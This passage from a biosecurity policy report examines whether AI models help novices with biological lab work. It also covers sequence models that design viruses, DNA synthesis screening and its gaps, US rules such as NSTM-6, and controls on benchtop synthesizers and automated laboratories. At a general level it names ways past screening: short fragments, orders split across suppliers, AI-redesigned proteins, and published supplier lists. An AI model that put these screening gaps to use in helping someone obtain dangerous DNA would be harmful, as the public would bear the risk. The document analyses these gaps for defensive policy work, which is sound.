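The other explanation is that the trial understates what models can do now. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for SecureBio and RAND. They focused on the DNA task, where participants had to choose the right pieces and method before starting any lab work, which a model can do on a computer.

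Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the chat-model group had a plan that could have worked, though the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly. Many had ordered several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. The original count made clumsy laboratory work seem to be the problem, because only 12 of the 56 finished the task. Those 12 were 41% of the people with a workable plan. The models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly written questions.

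Their figures also suggest a limit to what better advice could do. Sixty people in the group got as far as ordering materials. If all 60 had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12, and most would still have failed. Even 25 may be too high, since the people who found a workable plan may also have been more skilful.

Practical skill may be easier to acquire than the trial suggests, though. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) separates basic techniques, which people can learn in days or weeks, from the judgement to diagnose a new kind of failure, which takes years. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills, and that these are common. American universities awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.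 An attacker could also practise for much longer than eight weeks. But if so many people already have the skills, a model would add less to their lab work and would mainly contribute advice.

Righetti gives other reasons a trial might underestimate a model. Participants may be slow to learn how to use it, and outsiders may need months to build tools that make it more useful. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the people with chat models never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. However, those who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

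Newer models probably help novices more than the mid-2025 models did, because they no longer make some of the errors that made participants fail. The evidence doesn't show how much more they help, and it gives little reason to think a chat model can guide a complete beginner through a whole attack. The concern is better founded for people who already have some training and equipment, since they can spot bad advice and carry out the rest, though no trial has measured how much models help them.

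The remaining uncertainty is large enough to change the decision about restrictions. In the invented $100 billion example, an attempt has a 1% chance of reaching the outside defences while access is restricted. Suppose open access multiplied that chance by one of the figures from Hong and colleagues' trial:

| Effect of open access on the chance | Restriction is worth its cost until defences stop |
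|---|---|
| 0.74 times (bottom of the interval) | Never worth its cost |
| 1.42 times (central estimate) | 52% of attempts |
| 2.62 times (top of the interval) | 88% of attempts |

If a successful attack cost $1 trillion, the central estimate alone would justify the restriction until defences stopped 95% of attempts. The trial measured single laboratory tasks, not attacks, so these percentages only show how much the level of defence needed to lift the restriction depends on uplift.

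More trials would narrow the range. Righetti considers the $1.9 million cost of Hong and colleagues' trial affordable and would like a trial every six months. He says the main obstacle is finding people who can run them. Money is becoming available. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

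Righetti's schedule assumes that developers can act on the results. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, the developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards, and a few months of extra risk may be tolerable. He accepts that this reasoning fails for irreversible releases, such as open weights.

### Models trained on genetic sequences

Chat models learn mostly from text, while sequence models learn from DNA, RNA or protein sequences and can propose new ones. The two contribute to different stages of an attack. A chat model might help a novice copy a known pathogen. A sequence model might help a specialist design something new, including sequences that DNA suppliers may not recognise when they screen orders.

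Sequence models can already design working viruses. In August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation, announced that their Evo models had helped to design complete genomes. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infected and killed *E. coli* bacteria. Viruses that attack bacteria could lead to treatments for infections. Specialists chose the target, built the viruses and tested them, so the result doesn't show that a novice could do the same. It also doesn't show that anyone could design a virus that spreads among people.

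Brian Hie, a Stanford researcher who worked on Evo, told the New York Times that newer versions of the model could generate proteins that might help fight cancer, but could also create new toxins. Hindustan Times notes that a lightweight model can design viruses or toxins if its developers train it on good biological data. Restrictions on the largest chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't cover such a model.

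The difference between general AI models and specialised biology models is shrinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general models can design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary computer code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT‑6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to five targets, although specialised models helped to supply some sequences and select candidates. Users can direct the work in plain language, which takes less expertise than coordinating several specialised programs. A developer that restricted only its specialised biology models would therefore leave part of the same ability available in its general one.

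A February 2026 proposal would instead restrict training data, limiting access to a narrow band of data about pathogens and leaving other biological data open. This would hinder small developers as well as large ones, because a sequence model can't easily learn how changes to a virus affect its behaviour without examples. It would also interfere with less research than a limit on all biological models. But it couldn't retrieve data that people had already copied, or remove what existing models had learned.

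It also would not stop someone from copying a known virus whose sequence is already public, though without a sample they would still need someone to make the DNA.

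## How well DNA synthesis screening works

Most people who need custom DNA upload the sequence as a text file to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. Microbiologists spent $300,000 building the poliovirus genome from scratch in 2002. The same material would now cost less than $1,000, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Price no longer prevents many people from buying DNA, so it matters more whether the supplier checks the order.

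The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a think tank in Washington. Staff at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity projects, including some of the screening work they recommend, wrote the essay. With outside researchers, they looked at more than 200 other points where someone could hinder a biological attacker, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and judged none as promising as synthetic DNA. Nearly every way of engineering a virus that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA. Screeners can also learn something about a customer's purpose from an order for DNA, but almost nothing from an order for pipettes.

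### From order to delivery

In synthesis screening, software compares each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins to find any sequence of concern, meaning a stretch of DNA or RNA that contributes to a pathogen's or toxin's harmfulness. The supplier also checks the customer. Staff may look up the person's institution and publications, and check that the name isn't on a sanctions list.

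If the software flags an order, a person reviews it. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes this process from the perspective of the head of a company that sells synthetic DNA. Staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the sequence. A flag alone proves little, because a vaccine developer may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

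The reviewer can fill the order, delay it while asking for more information, or refuse it. A supplier that refuses can report the customer to the authorities. Without a report, the customer can take the same order to another company. Suppliers that keep records also help investigators trace DNA after an attack.

Comparing sequences is cheap, and some of the software is free. Checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer, while AI-assisted review cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical order for gene-length DNA costs $70 to $210. For a customer who orders once, the human check would add 7% to 20% to the price, and the AI-assisted check less than 2%. A shared credential could lower the cost further, because a researcher who buys from three companies must currently pass three separate checks.

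### Judging a sequence by what it does

Under the 2024 US rules, suppliers identified dangerous sequences mainly by their similarity to known sequences. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes these rules, under which researchers with federal life-science funding were to buy only from suppliers that complied. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers were to find the closest known match for each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA. If that match belonged to a pathogen or toxin on the government's control lists, the stretch was a sequence of concern, unless an unregulated organism had an identical one.

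Related organisms share many ordinary genes, so without the exception, software would flag a harmless gene just because a dangerous bacterium also carries it. Matching by resemblance can still flag a gene that has nothing to do with how a listed virus causes disease. It can also miss a harmful gene from an organism that isn't on any list, or a protein that someone has redesigned to look unfamiliar but still do the same thing.

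Judging a sequence by function means asking what it would do in a living thing. Rutgers University told its researchers that from 13 October 2026 the federal definition would include sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they had no connection with a regulated organism. Suppliers had little help preparing for this change. Less than two weeks before the deadline, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government still hadn't issued the promised guidance. About three weeks after the deadline, the White House replaced the entire framework.

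Functional screening requires knowing which sequences are harmful. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary group of suppliers, software developers and scientists, has categorised more than 1.1 million sequences so far. The task is large but finite, because only about 1,400 known viruses, bacteria and fungi cause disease in people, and few of those could threaten a whole country. A list of known functions can't include proteins that nobody has made before. To screen for those, suppliers would need software that predicts function from the sequence. Companies such as Fourth Eon Bio, a Sentinel Bio grantee, are trying to build it.

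A study published in Science in October 2025 found that AI protein-design tools from around 2023 could already rewrite sequences of concern so that screening software failed to detect them. Developers have since patched the software. According to IFP, when scientists made a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way, the proteins didn't reliably keep their original function.

Redesigning a protein to evade screening software may also stop it working, so a sequence that gets past the software isn't necessarily dangerous. But the laboratory evidence on this covers only a few proteins and older design tools, and a patch to the software helps only the suppliers that install it.

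IFP concluded in June that AI-enabled evasion wasn't the most urgent problem, because an attacker could go to a supplier that doesn't screen. Sentinel Bio was more concerned five months later, warning in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) that AI agents' abilities may make many current screening procedures inadequate without further patches.

### Who screens, and what test orders have found

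There appears to be no public figure for the share of suppliers that screen. Many screen voluntarily through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with members in the United States, Europe, Britain and China. IFP considers voluntary screening too patchy to stop a determined attacker.

About 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA. China has 33% of them, the United States 25% and the European Union 11%. If every American and EU company screened its orders and no others did, screening would cover 36% of companies. Adding every Chinese company would raise that to 69%. The share of orders screened could differ, because a few large suppliers may handle much of the trade. But an attacker needs only one company willing to fill the order, so the number of small suppliers that don't screen matters too.

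Suppliers have commercial reasons not to screen. They pay for the checks and lose sales when they refuse an order, while everyone shares the benefit. Nobody is known to have built a bioweapon from synthetic DNA, so a supplier may reasonably think any one order is very unlikely to cause harm. It may also expect to escape blame, because investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its maker without good records.

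In red-team tests, researchers pose as attackers to see how screening works in practice. In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered and received part of the smallpox genome by post, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The IFP essay describes its own test nearly two decades later, in which a short fragment of the Ebola genome arrived at a shared office and nobody asked the buyers any questions. Neither fragment could cause an infection by itself, and a single order is little evidence about the whole industry.

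In a much larger study, published in Nature Communications, MIT researchers placed orders with 38 suppliers for pieces of DNA that encode either the toxin ricin or the 1918 influenza virus. According to a passage of the paper quoted in Fleetwood's *'Critical Loophole' in U.S. Biosecurity Rules*, the suppliers together sent enough pieces to make the complete sequences several times over. Tests with harmless DNA confirmed that a skilled person could have joined the pieces.

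Neither the researchers nor the suppliers broke the law, because US rules on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins cover complete sequences that can produce a harmful agent, but not fragments that someone could assemble into one. The study is therefore strong evidence that a customer can collect the parts of a dangerous virus, but weaker evidence about the accuracy of screening software, since a supplier could recognise a fragment and still decide to ship it. The researchers conclude that accurate screening alone can't solve the problem while the rules don't cover fragments.

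IFP also refers to three unpublished studies, one of which its authors helped conduct. It says they confirm that screening is too weak across the industry, and that some suppliers that claimed to follow the 2024 framework didn't screen well enough. The authors withheld the studies to avoid revealing particular weaknesses, which is sensible but means outsiders have to trust an organisation that campaigns for stronger screening. The published study is at least consistent with these findings.

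### Why short fragments weaken screening

Most screening was designed for gene-length DNA, which is difficult to make accurately and comes from relatively few companies. Short pieces, or oligonucleotides (oligos), are harder to control. A long sequence may clearly belong to one virus, but a short piece of it could also occur in many harmless organisms, so a supplier that flagged every possible match would delay many ordinary orders.

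There may also be as many as 1,000 oligo makers, up to five times the number of companies that make gene-length DNA. To reach 80% coverage, about 800 oligo makers would have to screen orders, compared with 160 makers of gene-length DNA. When a customer spreads purchases across several companies, each sees only its own part, so the companies would have to share information to notice that the pieces belong together.

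Until recently, the difficulty of joining many short pieces of DNA (oligos) gave some protection. In their November assessment, Monrad and colleagues say that new techniques for assembling genomes from oligos have made gene-length screening "insufficient as a standalone safeguard". Sentinel Bio has promoted this kind of screening for years, which makes the admission somewhat more credible. Monrad and colleagues still expect screening to work if it covers shorter sequences, but say they would give it lower priority if it became less reliable than they had hoped.

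SecureDNA, a free screening system, can already check sequences as short as 30 nucleotides with few false alarms, according to IFP. Researchers have also begun work on a clearing house where suppliers could detect when a customer has split an order among several of them. This would be harder to arrange than a software update, because many competing companies would have to share information about their customers.

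### The rules in the United States

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how American screening practice has developed through a series of reactive steps since the poliovirus work of 2002. The White House took the latest step on 5 November 2026, when it issued NSTM-6, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, 15 months late. Agencies will phase in the policy over 340 days, and it takes full effect in October 2027.

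The policy covers anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient. They must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesizers, only from approved "Adherent Suppliers". According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, each supplier must:

- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
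- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The main improvement over the 2024 framework is that suppliers can no longer just declare that they comply. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and place test orders. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so an investigation won't depend entirely on a supplier deciding to contact them. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against their whole university.

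The policy doesn't cover private buyers. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. An attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the policy will stop attackers mainly if suppliers decide to screen all their customers the same way. Many may do so, since running two systems is inconvenient, but nothing requires it.

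Biosecurity experts who spoke to the journal *Science* gave the policy qualified praise, as reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make DNA harder to misuse, but he worries that attackers could collect pieces shorter than the 50-nucleotide limit. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering a new sequence, and also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

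A later administration could also revise the policy without asking Congress. Two bills would put screening into law:

| Bill | Main sponsors | Introduced in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3741 | Senators Cotton (Republican) and Klobuchar (Democrat) | 29 January | Not passed by 12 November |
| H.R. 10197 | Representatives Pfluger (Republican) and Houlahan (Democrat) | 31 August | Referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee; not passed by 12 November |

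S. 3741 would direct the Commerce Department to make gene-synthesis companies screen their orders and customers, whoever pays for the DNA. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* adds that the bill would set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools and order a review of gaps in federal oversight. The House bill is narrower, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records no progress on it beyond its referral to committee. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Gammack supports a national law partly because California is considering its own, and rules that differ by state would be easy to avoid.

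Both bills have allies in the AI industry. In an open letter published on 3 June 2026 and reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), AI executives, scientists and former officials called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI among the signatories. The letter appeared months before the House bill, and Congress has not yet enacted these requirements.

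DNA manufacturers signed the letter along with AI executives, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). FAI is a think tank that helped to organise the letter. The AI executives give up little by supporting rules for another industry. The manufacturers would have to follow the rules themselves, but those that already screen would benefit if their competitors had to bear the same cost.

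### Suppliers in other countries

The European Union's Biotech Act, a package that mostly loosens regulation, includes screening as a security measure. Britain named mandatory screening a priority in its 2025 biological security strategy, and New Zealand has introduced legislation. No government had put a mandate into practice when IFP reviewed these efforts in June.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that mandatory screening would bring Britain £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. That implies costs of about £60 million a year and benefits of about £210 million. The benefits come from avoiding pandemics, so the result depends on an uncertain estimate of how likely a pandemic from synthetic DNA is.

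Outside the United States, China matters most for screening because it has the most suppliers. IFP reports that leading Chinese companies have improved their biosecurity, but it doesn't mention a national screening mandate. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* recommends that the two governments discuss a mandate in their AI talks. It argues that Chinese developers' preference for open models makes safeguards inside the models harder to enforce, so checks on physical materials are more useful. Screening also wouldn't require either government to slow its AI industry.

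US rules may influence foreign suppliers even without an agreement. IFP spoke to a German company that had begun using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the American market could spread screening worldwide in this way. But this incentive is weak for companies that don't sell to American researchers, and attackers can order from them too.

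### What the 2030 targets would achieve

IFP has set four targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers. In realistic tests, 90% of suppliers should correctly identify sequences of concern. Attackers shouldn't be able to tell which suppliers would let an order through, and legitimate customers should still be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily.

Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen and that 90% of those catch a particular dangerous order. If an attacker chooses a supplier at random, the chance that screening catches the order is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. The other 28% consists of a 20% chance of choosing a supplier that doesn't screen and an 8% chance of choosing one that screens but misses the order. Even 72% is below the 90% break-even share in the invented $100 billion example.

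Refusing an order is less effective if the attacker can try another supplier. If each supplier has a 72% chance of catching the order, the chance that three randomly chosen suppliers all catch it is 0.72 × 0.72 × 0.72, or 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of getting the DNA from at least one of them. But if the first supplier reports the order and the police stop the attacker before a second attempt, the chance of success stays at 28%.

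The same calculation for other levels of screening shows how much reporting matters:

| Suppliers that screen | Screening suppliers that catch the order | Attacker succeeds within three tries, with no reporting | Attacker succeeds if the first flag ends the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 90% | 97% | 68% |
| 80% | 50% | 94% | 60% |
| 80% | 90% | 63% | 28% |
| 100% | 90% | 27% | 10% |

The first row assumes that only American and European suppliers screen. With no reporting, an attacker with three tries would almost always succeed. At 80% coverage, effective reporting would lower the attacker's chance of success to 28%, about the same as if every supplier in the world screened but there was no reporting.

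Police won't act on every flag, and most flagged customers will be innocent. If each flag has a 50% chance of ending the attempt and the attacker otherwise keeps trying, the attacker eventually succeeds 44% of the time. If that chance is 90%, the attacker succeeds 30% of the time. An investigation can be useful without being certain to stop the attacker, but it has to start before the attacker finds a supplier that will fill the order.

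Because attackers can try repeatedly, a small increase in coverage also achieves little when coverage is low. If 90% of screening suppliers catch the order and nobody reports it, raising coverage from 10% to 20% lowers the attacker's chance of success over three tries from 99.9% to 99.4%, while raising it from 70% to 80% lowers that chance from 75% to 63%. IFP's more detailed model, which includes deterrence, repeated attempts and the chance of arrest, follows the same pattern, with risk starting to fall quickly once coverage passes 50–60%. IFP treats 80% as a target rather than a threshold, since risk doesn't change suddenly at that point.

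These calculations assume that attackers choose suppliers at random and that suppliers make independent mistakes. If many suppliers use the same software, an order that one misses may get past all of them. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from one of them, with a 100% chance of success whether coverage is 10% or 80%.

IFP therefore wants attackers to remain uncertain. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where owners began to use LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. The comparison probably overstates how well DNA screening would deter attackers. A car thief steals repeatedly and will eventually take a car with a transmitter, whereas a biological attacker may need to succeed only once. Someone prepared to kill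 thousands of people may also be harder to deter than someone who steals for money.

NSTM-6 makes it harder to keep attackers unsure which suppliers screen. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, says the health department will publish a list of Adherent Suppliers. Researchers need the list to know which suppliers they may buy from, but IFP had warned five months earlier that such a list would show attackers which ones to avoid. An unlisted supplier may still screen, so an attacker who orders from one can't be sure of avoiding the checks. If Congress required every supplier in the American market to screen, attackers could no longer use the list to find an American company that could legally skip screening, though they could still look for one abroad.

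## Controls on laboratory equipment, materials and services

Someone who can't buy DNA from a supplier could make it on their own machine, hire a laboratory, or obtain an existing plasmid or live pathogen. A buyer whose DNA order is filled must still turn the DNA into a working agent, which may take some of the same equipment and services.

In the United States, controls on these sources are uneven:

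| Source | Main control | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Benchtop synthesizers | Federally funded buyers must choose machines that screen every job | Private buyers, and machines already in use |
| Contract laboratories | Companies mostly vet their own clients, though federal rules apply to work with listed pathogens | No general duty to check what a project is for |
| Automated laboratories | As for contract laboratories | The same, and fewer staff may see the work |
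| Plasmids | The health department recommends checking recipients and recording transfers | Laboratories can copy and share plasmids without a new DNA order |
| Live pathogens | Laboratories must register to hold the most dangerous ones | Natural sources and smuggled samples |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) identifies DNA synthesis rules and export controls as the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful agents from scratch, but warns that enforcement isn't keeping up as the work gets technically easier.

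### Benchtop synthesizers

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so no outside company has to see the sequence. Scientists have good reasons to want one. DNA Script says its SYNTAX machine makes short pieces of DNA within a few hours, while laboratories far from the main factories in Europe and the United States may wait a long time for deliveries. According to The Scientist's *DNA Script expands global access to on-demand DNA synthesis with distributor agreements*, the company now has distributors for Latin America, South Korea and Japan.

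Under NSTM-6, the US screening policy of November 2026, a machine that makes genetic sequences must refuse each job unless a screener verified by NIST, the federal standards agency, authorises it. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines, but NTI considers the new policy stronger because it controls each job. A check at the point of sale can't account for a laboratory that later shares or sells its machine.

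The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Some laboratories presumably want this because their sequences are confidential or their internet is unreliable. But an offline machine can't be updated as soon as someone finds a gap in the screening. Screening companies had fixed the weakness to AI-redesigned proteins by the time the study revealing it appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. A machine that had stayed offline would still have had the old software. NIST could reduce this risk by limiting how long a machine may go without an update.

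The owner of a benchtop machine could also try to tamper with it, whereas a DNA supplier keeps its machines in its own building. Similarly, users can try to tamper with their own copies of an open-weight model, but a closed model's developer keeps control of the weights.

NSTM-6 applies only to new machines, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points to the many already in laboratories. 王 reports that the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but doesn't require it. The 2024 framework addressed older machines by asking manufacturers to sell their proprietary reagents, the chemicals a machine uses up, only to legitimate customers, according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024). This applied even to people who had bought a machine before the framework existed. A manufacturer that is the only source of these chemicals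 can effectively stop a suspicious owner from using the machine.

NSTM-6 does not cover buyers without federal life-science funding and has no force abroad. Britain sets out its expectations for benchtop equipment in guidance, DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024). Before NSTM-6, the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* judged both national and international rules inadequate. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every manufacturer in the American market, including for machines sold to foreign customers.

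Very few people work on these gaps. In June IFP counted fewer than 50 people worldwide who worked full-time on DNA synthesis security. In November Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio wrote that, as far as they could tell, "not a single person" worked full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers, which they consider necessary to meet their 2030 targets. Manufacturers' staff may do some of this work alongside other jobs, but Sentinel Bio is still looking for someone to take charge of the problem.

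### Contract and automated laboratories

A contract research organisation does laboratory work for clients, such as drug companies that lack the staff or equipment for an experiment. An attacker who lacks practical skill could try to hire one. Few of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial could complete the core laboratory tasks themselves. But a contract laboratory's staff are experts and may recognise a suspicious project.

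The US government has paid more attention to who owns these companies than to what their clients order. In June 2026 it put WuXi AppTec, one of the largest, on a list of Chinese military companies, then removed it after a court injunction in August. Another list, of "biotechnology companies of concern", is due by 18 December, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). These lists may reduce American dependence on China, but they wouldn't stop a malicious client from approaching an American laboratory.

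A separate policy, issued in July, limits federal funding for research that could make pathogens more dangerous. According to the policy, as quoted by the law firm Jones Day (2026), stopping all such work by American organisations would require further legislation. As with DNA screening, the rules are weakest for people who spend their own money.

In an automated laboratory, robots do much of the handling, and some clients can direct experiments remotely. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT‑5 to one. They tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds of experiments to find a cheaper way to make a standard protein. Hindustan Times reports that the cost of ingredients fell about 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram of protein, and that people still had to keep the laboratory running.

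Someone who mixed one composition every five minutes would need about 375 eight-hour days to match that. Automation can clearly replace a lot of repetitive labour, but the experiment is weaker evidence that it can replace skill, because the robots repeated one kind of reaction with an easily measured result. Making a virus combines several procedures, including growing living cells, and a failure at any stage may be hard to diagnose.

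If later systems can handle that variety, a customer's lack of practical skill will offer much less protection, and good advice from a model will become more dangerous. The laboratory's operator would then be in a strong position to prevent misuse, because it knows who the customer is and can review the instructions before the robots carry them out.

Sentinel Bio has started a programme on contract and automated laboratories, plasmids and live pathogens. Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to design effective safeguards across the biological supply chain without hindering scientists.

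### Plasmids and live pathogens

A plasmid is a small circle of DNA that scientists use to carry genes into cells. Bacteria copy plasmids as they grow, so a laboratory that has one can make more and give them to colleagues. Synthesis screening covers the original order for the DNA, but not necessarily later copying or sharing.

US health department guidance is meant to cover these later transfers. ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening* recommends that anyone who passes on DNA containing a sequence of concern check that the recipient is legitimate, and that everyone involved keep records. Stricter federal rules can apply to a plasmid that carries a complete toxin gene.

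Live pathogens are the most tightly controlled of these materials. An American laboratory must register with the government before it can hold any pathogen on a list of the most dangerous ones, and the FBI vets the people who will have access. Access to the right strain can matter a great deal, since Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax attack used a harmless one. But registration can't control pathogens in nature, and it does little about smuggled samples.

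Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* finds that US border agents can seize suspect biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. Genetic material made in a laboratory can look like a routine sample. Officials have discovered unlicensed laboratories only by accident. However, an illegal shipment isn't good evidence of a planned attack, because some legitimate researchers break transport rules to avoid delays.

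Some improvements wouldn't require new rules. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) lists better enforcement of existing protections for materials and equipment as a priority.

### Combining weak signals

An attacker who uses several companies may look only slightly odd to each one. Monrad and colleagues want to combine these weak signals and pass them to law enforcement. They consider this an increasingly important addition to refusals and access controls.

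As an invented example, suppose three companies each flag 60% of attackers and 2% of innocent customers, and 100,000 innocent people use all three. The outcome depends on how many flags it takes to refer someone to the police:

| Rule for referral | Attackers referred | Innocent people referred |
|---|---|---|
| A flag from one company working alone | 60% | 2,000 |
| A flag from any of the three | 94% | About 5,900 |
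| Flags from at least two | 65% | About 120 |
| Flags from all three | 22% | About 1 |

Requiring two flags would catch slightly more attackers than one company working alone, and would refer about a seventeenth as many innocent people. This assumes that each company's mistakes are independent, which is optimistic. A vaccine researcher who studies a dangerous virus could look suspicious to all three companies for the same innocent reason. Many of the false alarms would involve the scientists whose work is most useful for defence.

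Sharing signals also reduces privacy. To match flags on the same person, companies have to share names or other identifiers, and they may also reveal unpublished research or trade secrets. If companies shared only flagged cases, most customers' purchases would stay private, but nobody would notice a dangerous combination of purchases that each looked ordinary. If they shared every purchase, someone would hold a record of what nearly every biologist buys. A workable system would need limits on who can search the records and how long the records are kept, and a way for scientists to challenge a mistaken report.

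In RAND's *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) propose that AI tools for biological design keep logs that other people can verify. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions* also recommends checking logs before making DNA. A supplier with an order for an unfamiliar sequence might then be able to see how the customer designed it.

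The proposal is at an early stage, and Berke and colleagues want developers to help identify what would make it hard to adopt. It would work less well for open-weight tools, because users can modify them and nobody else has to see the records. Suppliers could ask more questions when a customer has no log, but many honest customers wouldn't have one either.

Records may discourage some attackers even if nobody spots the pattern in time. The open letter that FAI helped organise in June argued that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know investigators can trace it.

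### Detecting and treating an outbreak

If an attacker gets past all these checks, doctors may be the first to notice, when patients arrive with an unexplained illness. Early-warning sequencing could reveal the outbreak sooner. Laboratories read the genetic material in samples such as wastewater and look for known pathogens or for unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common, so they don't have to guess in advance which pathogen to test for.

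Suppose an attack infects 100 people with a new virus, and total infections double every five days. The total would reach 6,400 after 30 days and about 410,000 after 60. Detecting the outbreak a month earlier could therefore prevent many more infections, but some people would already be infected, and health officials would still have to act on the warning.

Vaccines take longer. The first COVID-19 vaccines took eleven months, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, aims to cut that to 100 days. At the growth rate in the example, infections could still increase about a millionfold in that time if nothing slowed them. If masks and isolation stretched the doubling time to 30 days, infections would increase only tenfold.

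Governments can stockpile masks before anyone knows what the next pathogen will be. The Center for AI Safety's *Biosecurity and AI* recommends developing better protective equipment, storing it for essential workers, and speeding up every stage of getting vaccines to people, from design to distribution.

Treatment can be much faster when a drug already exists and the disease doesn't spread between people. After the 2001 anthrax letters, 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died, and decontaminating postal buildings cost over $200 million.

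RAND also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, according to Axios, since an attacker has less reason to try if the attack is likely to fail. That might deter a state seeking a military advantage but would have less effect on someone who would be satisfied with a few deaths.

States may also refrain from biological attacks if they expect investigators to identify them. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense thinks investigators have become better at tracing such attacks since 2001 but still aren't fully ready. The commission warns that AI could help someone design an agent that existing methods can't trace, though AI could also improve those methods.

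In the break-even formula, detection and treatment mainly reduce L, the average loss from a successful attack. In the earlier invented example, a faster response that cut that loss from $1 trillion to $100 billion would lower the break-even point for a model restriction from 99% of attempts stopped to 90%.

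## How fast attackers find software flaws and defenders patch them

Publishing a software fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so a flaw can be most dangerous between the fix's release and its installation. Attackers have used AI to work much faster in that period. Many system owners still take weeks or months to install fixes, and the latest figures show them getting slower.

### From discovery to a verified fix

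A flaw that someone finds and repairs goes through six steps:

1. Discovery: someone notices a mistake in a program that an attacker could exploit.
2. Report: the finder tells the program's maker privately.
3. Fix: the maker reproduces the problem, corrects the code and checks that the correction doesn't break anything else.
4. Release: the maker publishes the update, usually with a notice of which versions need it.
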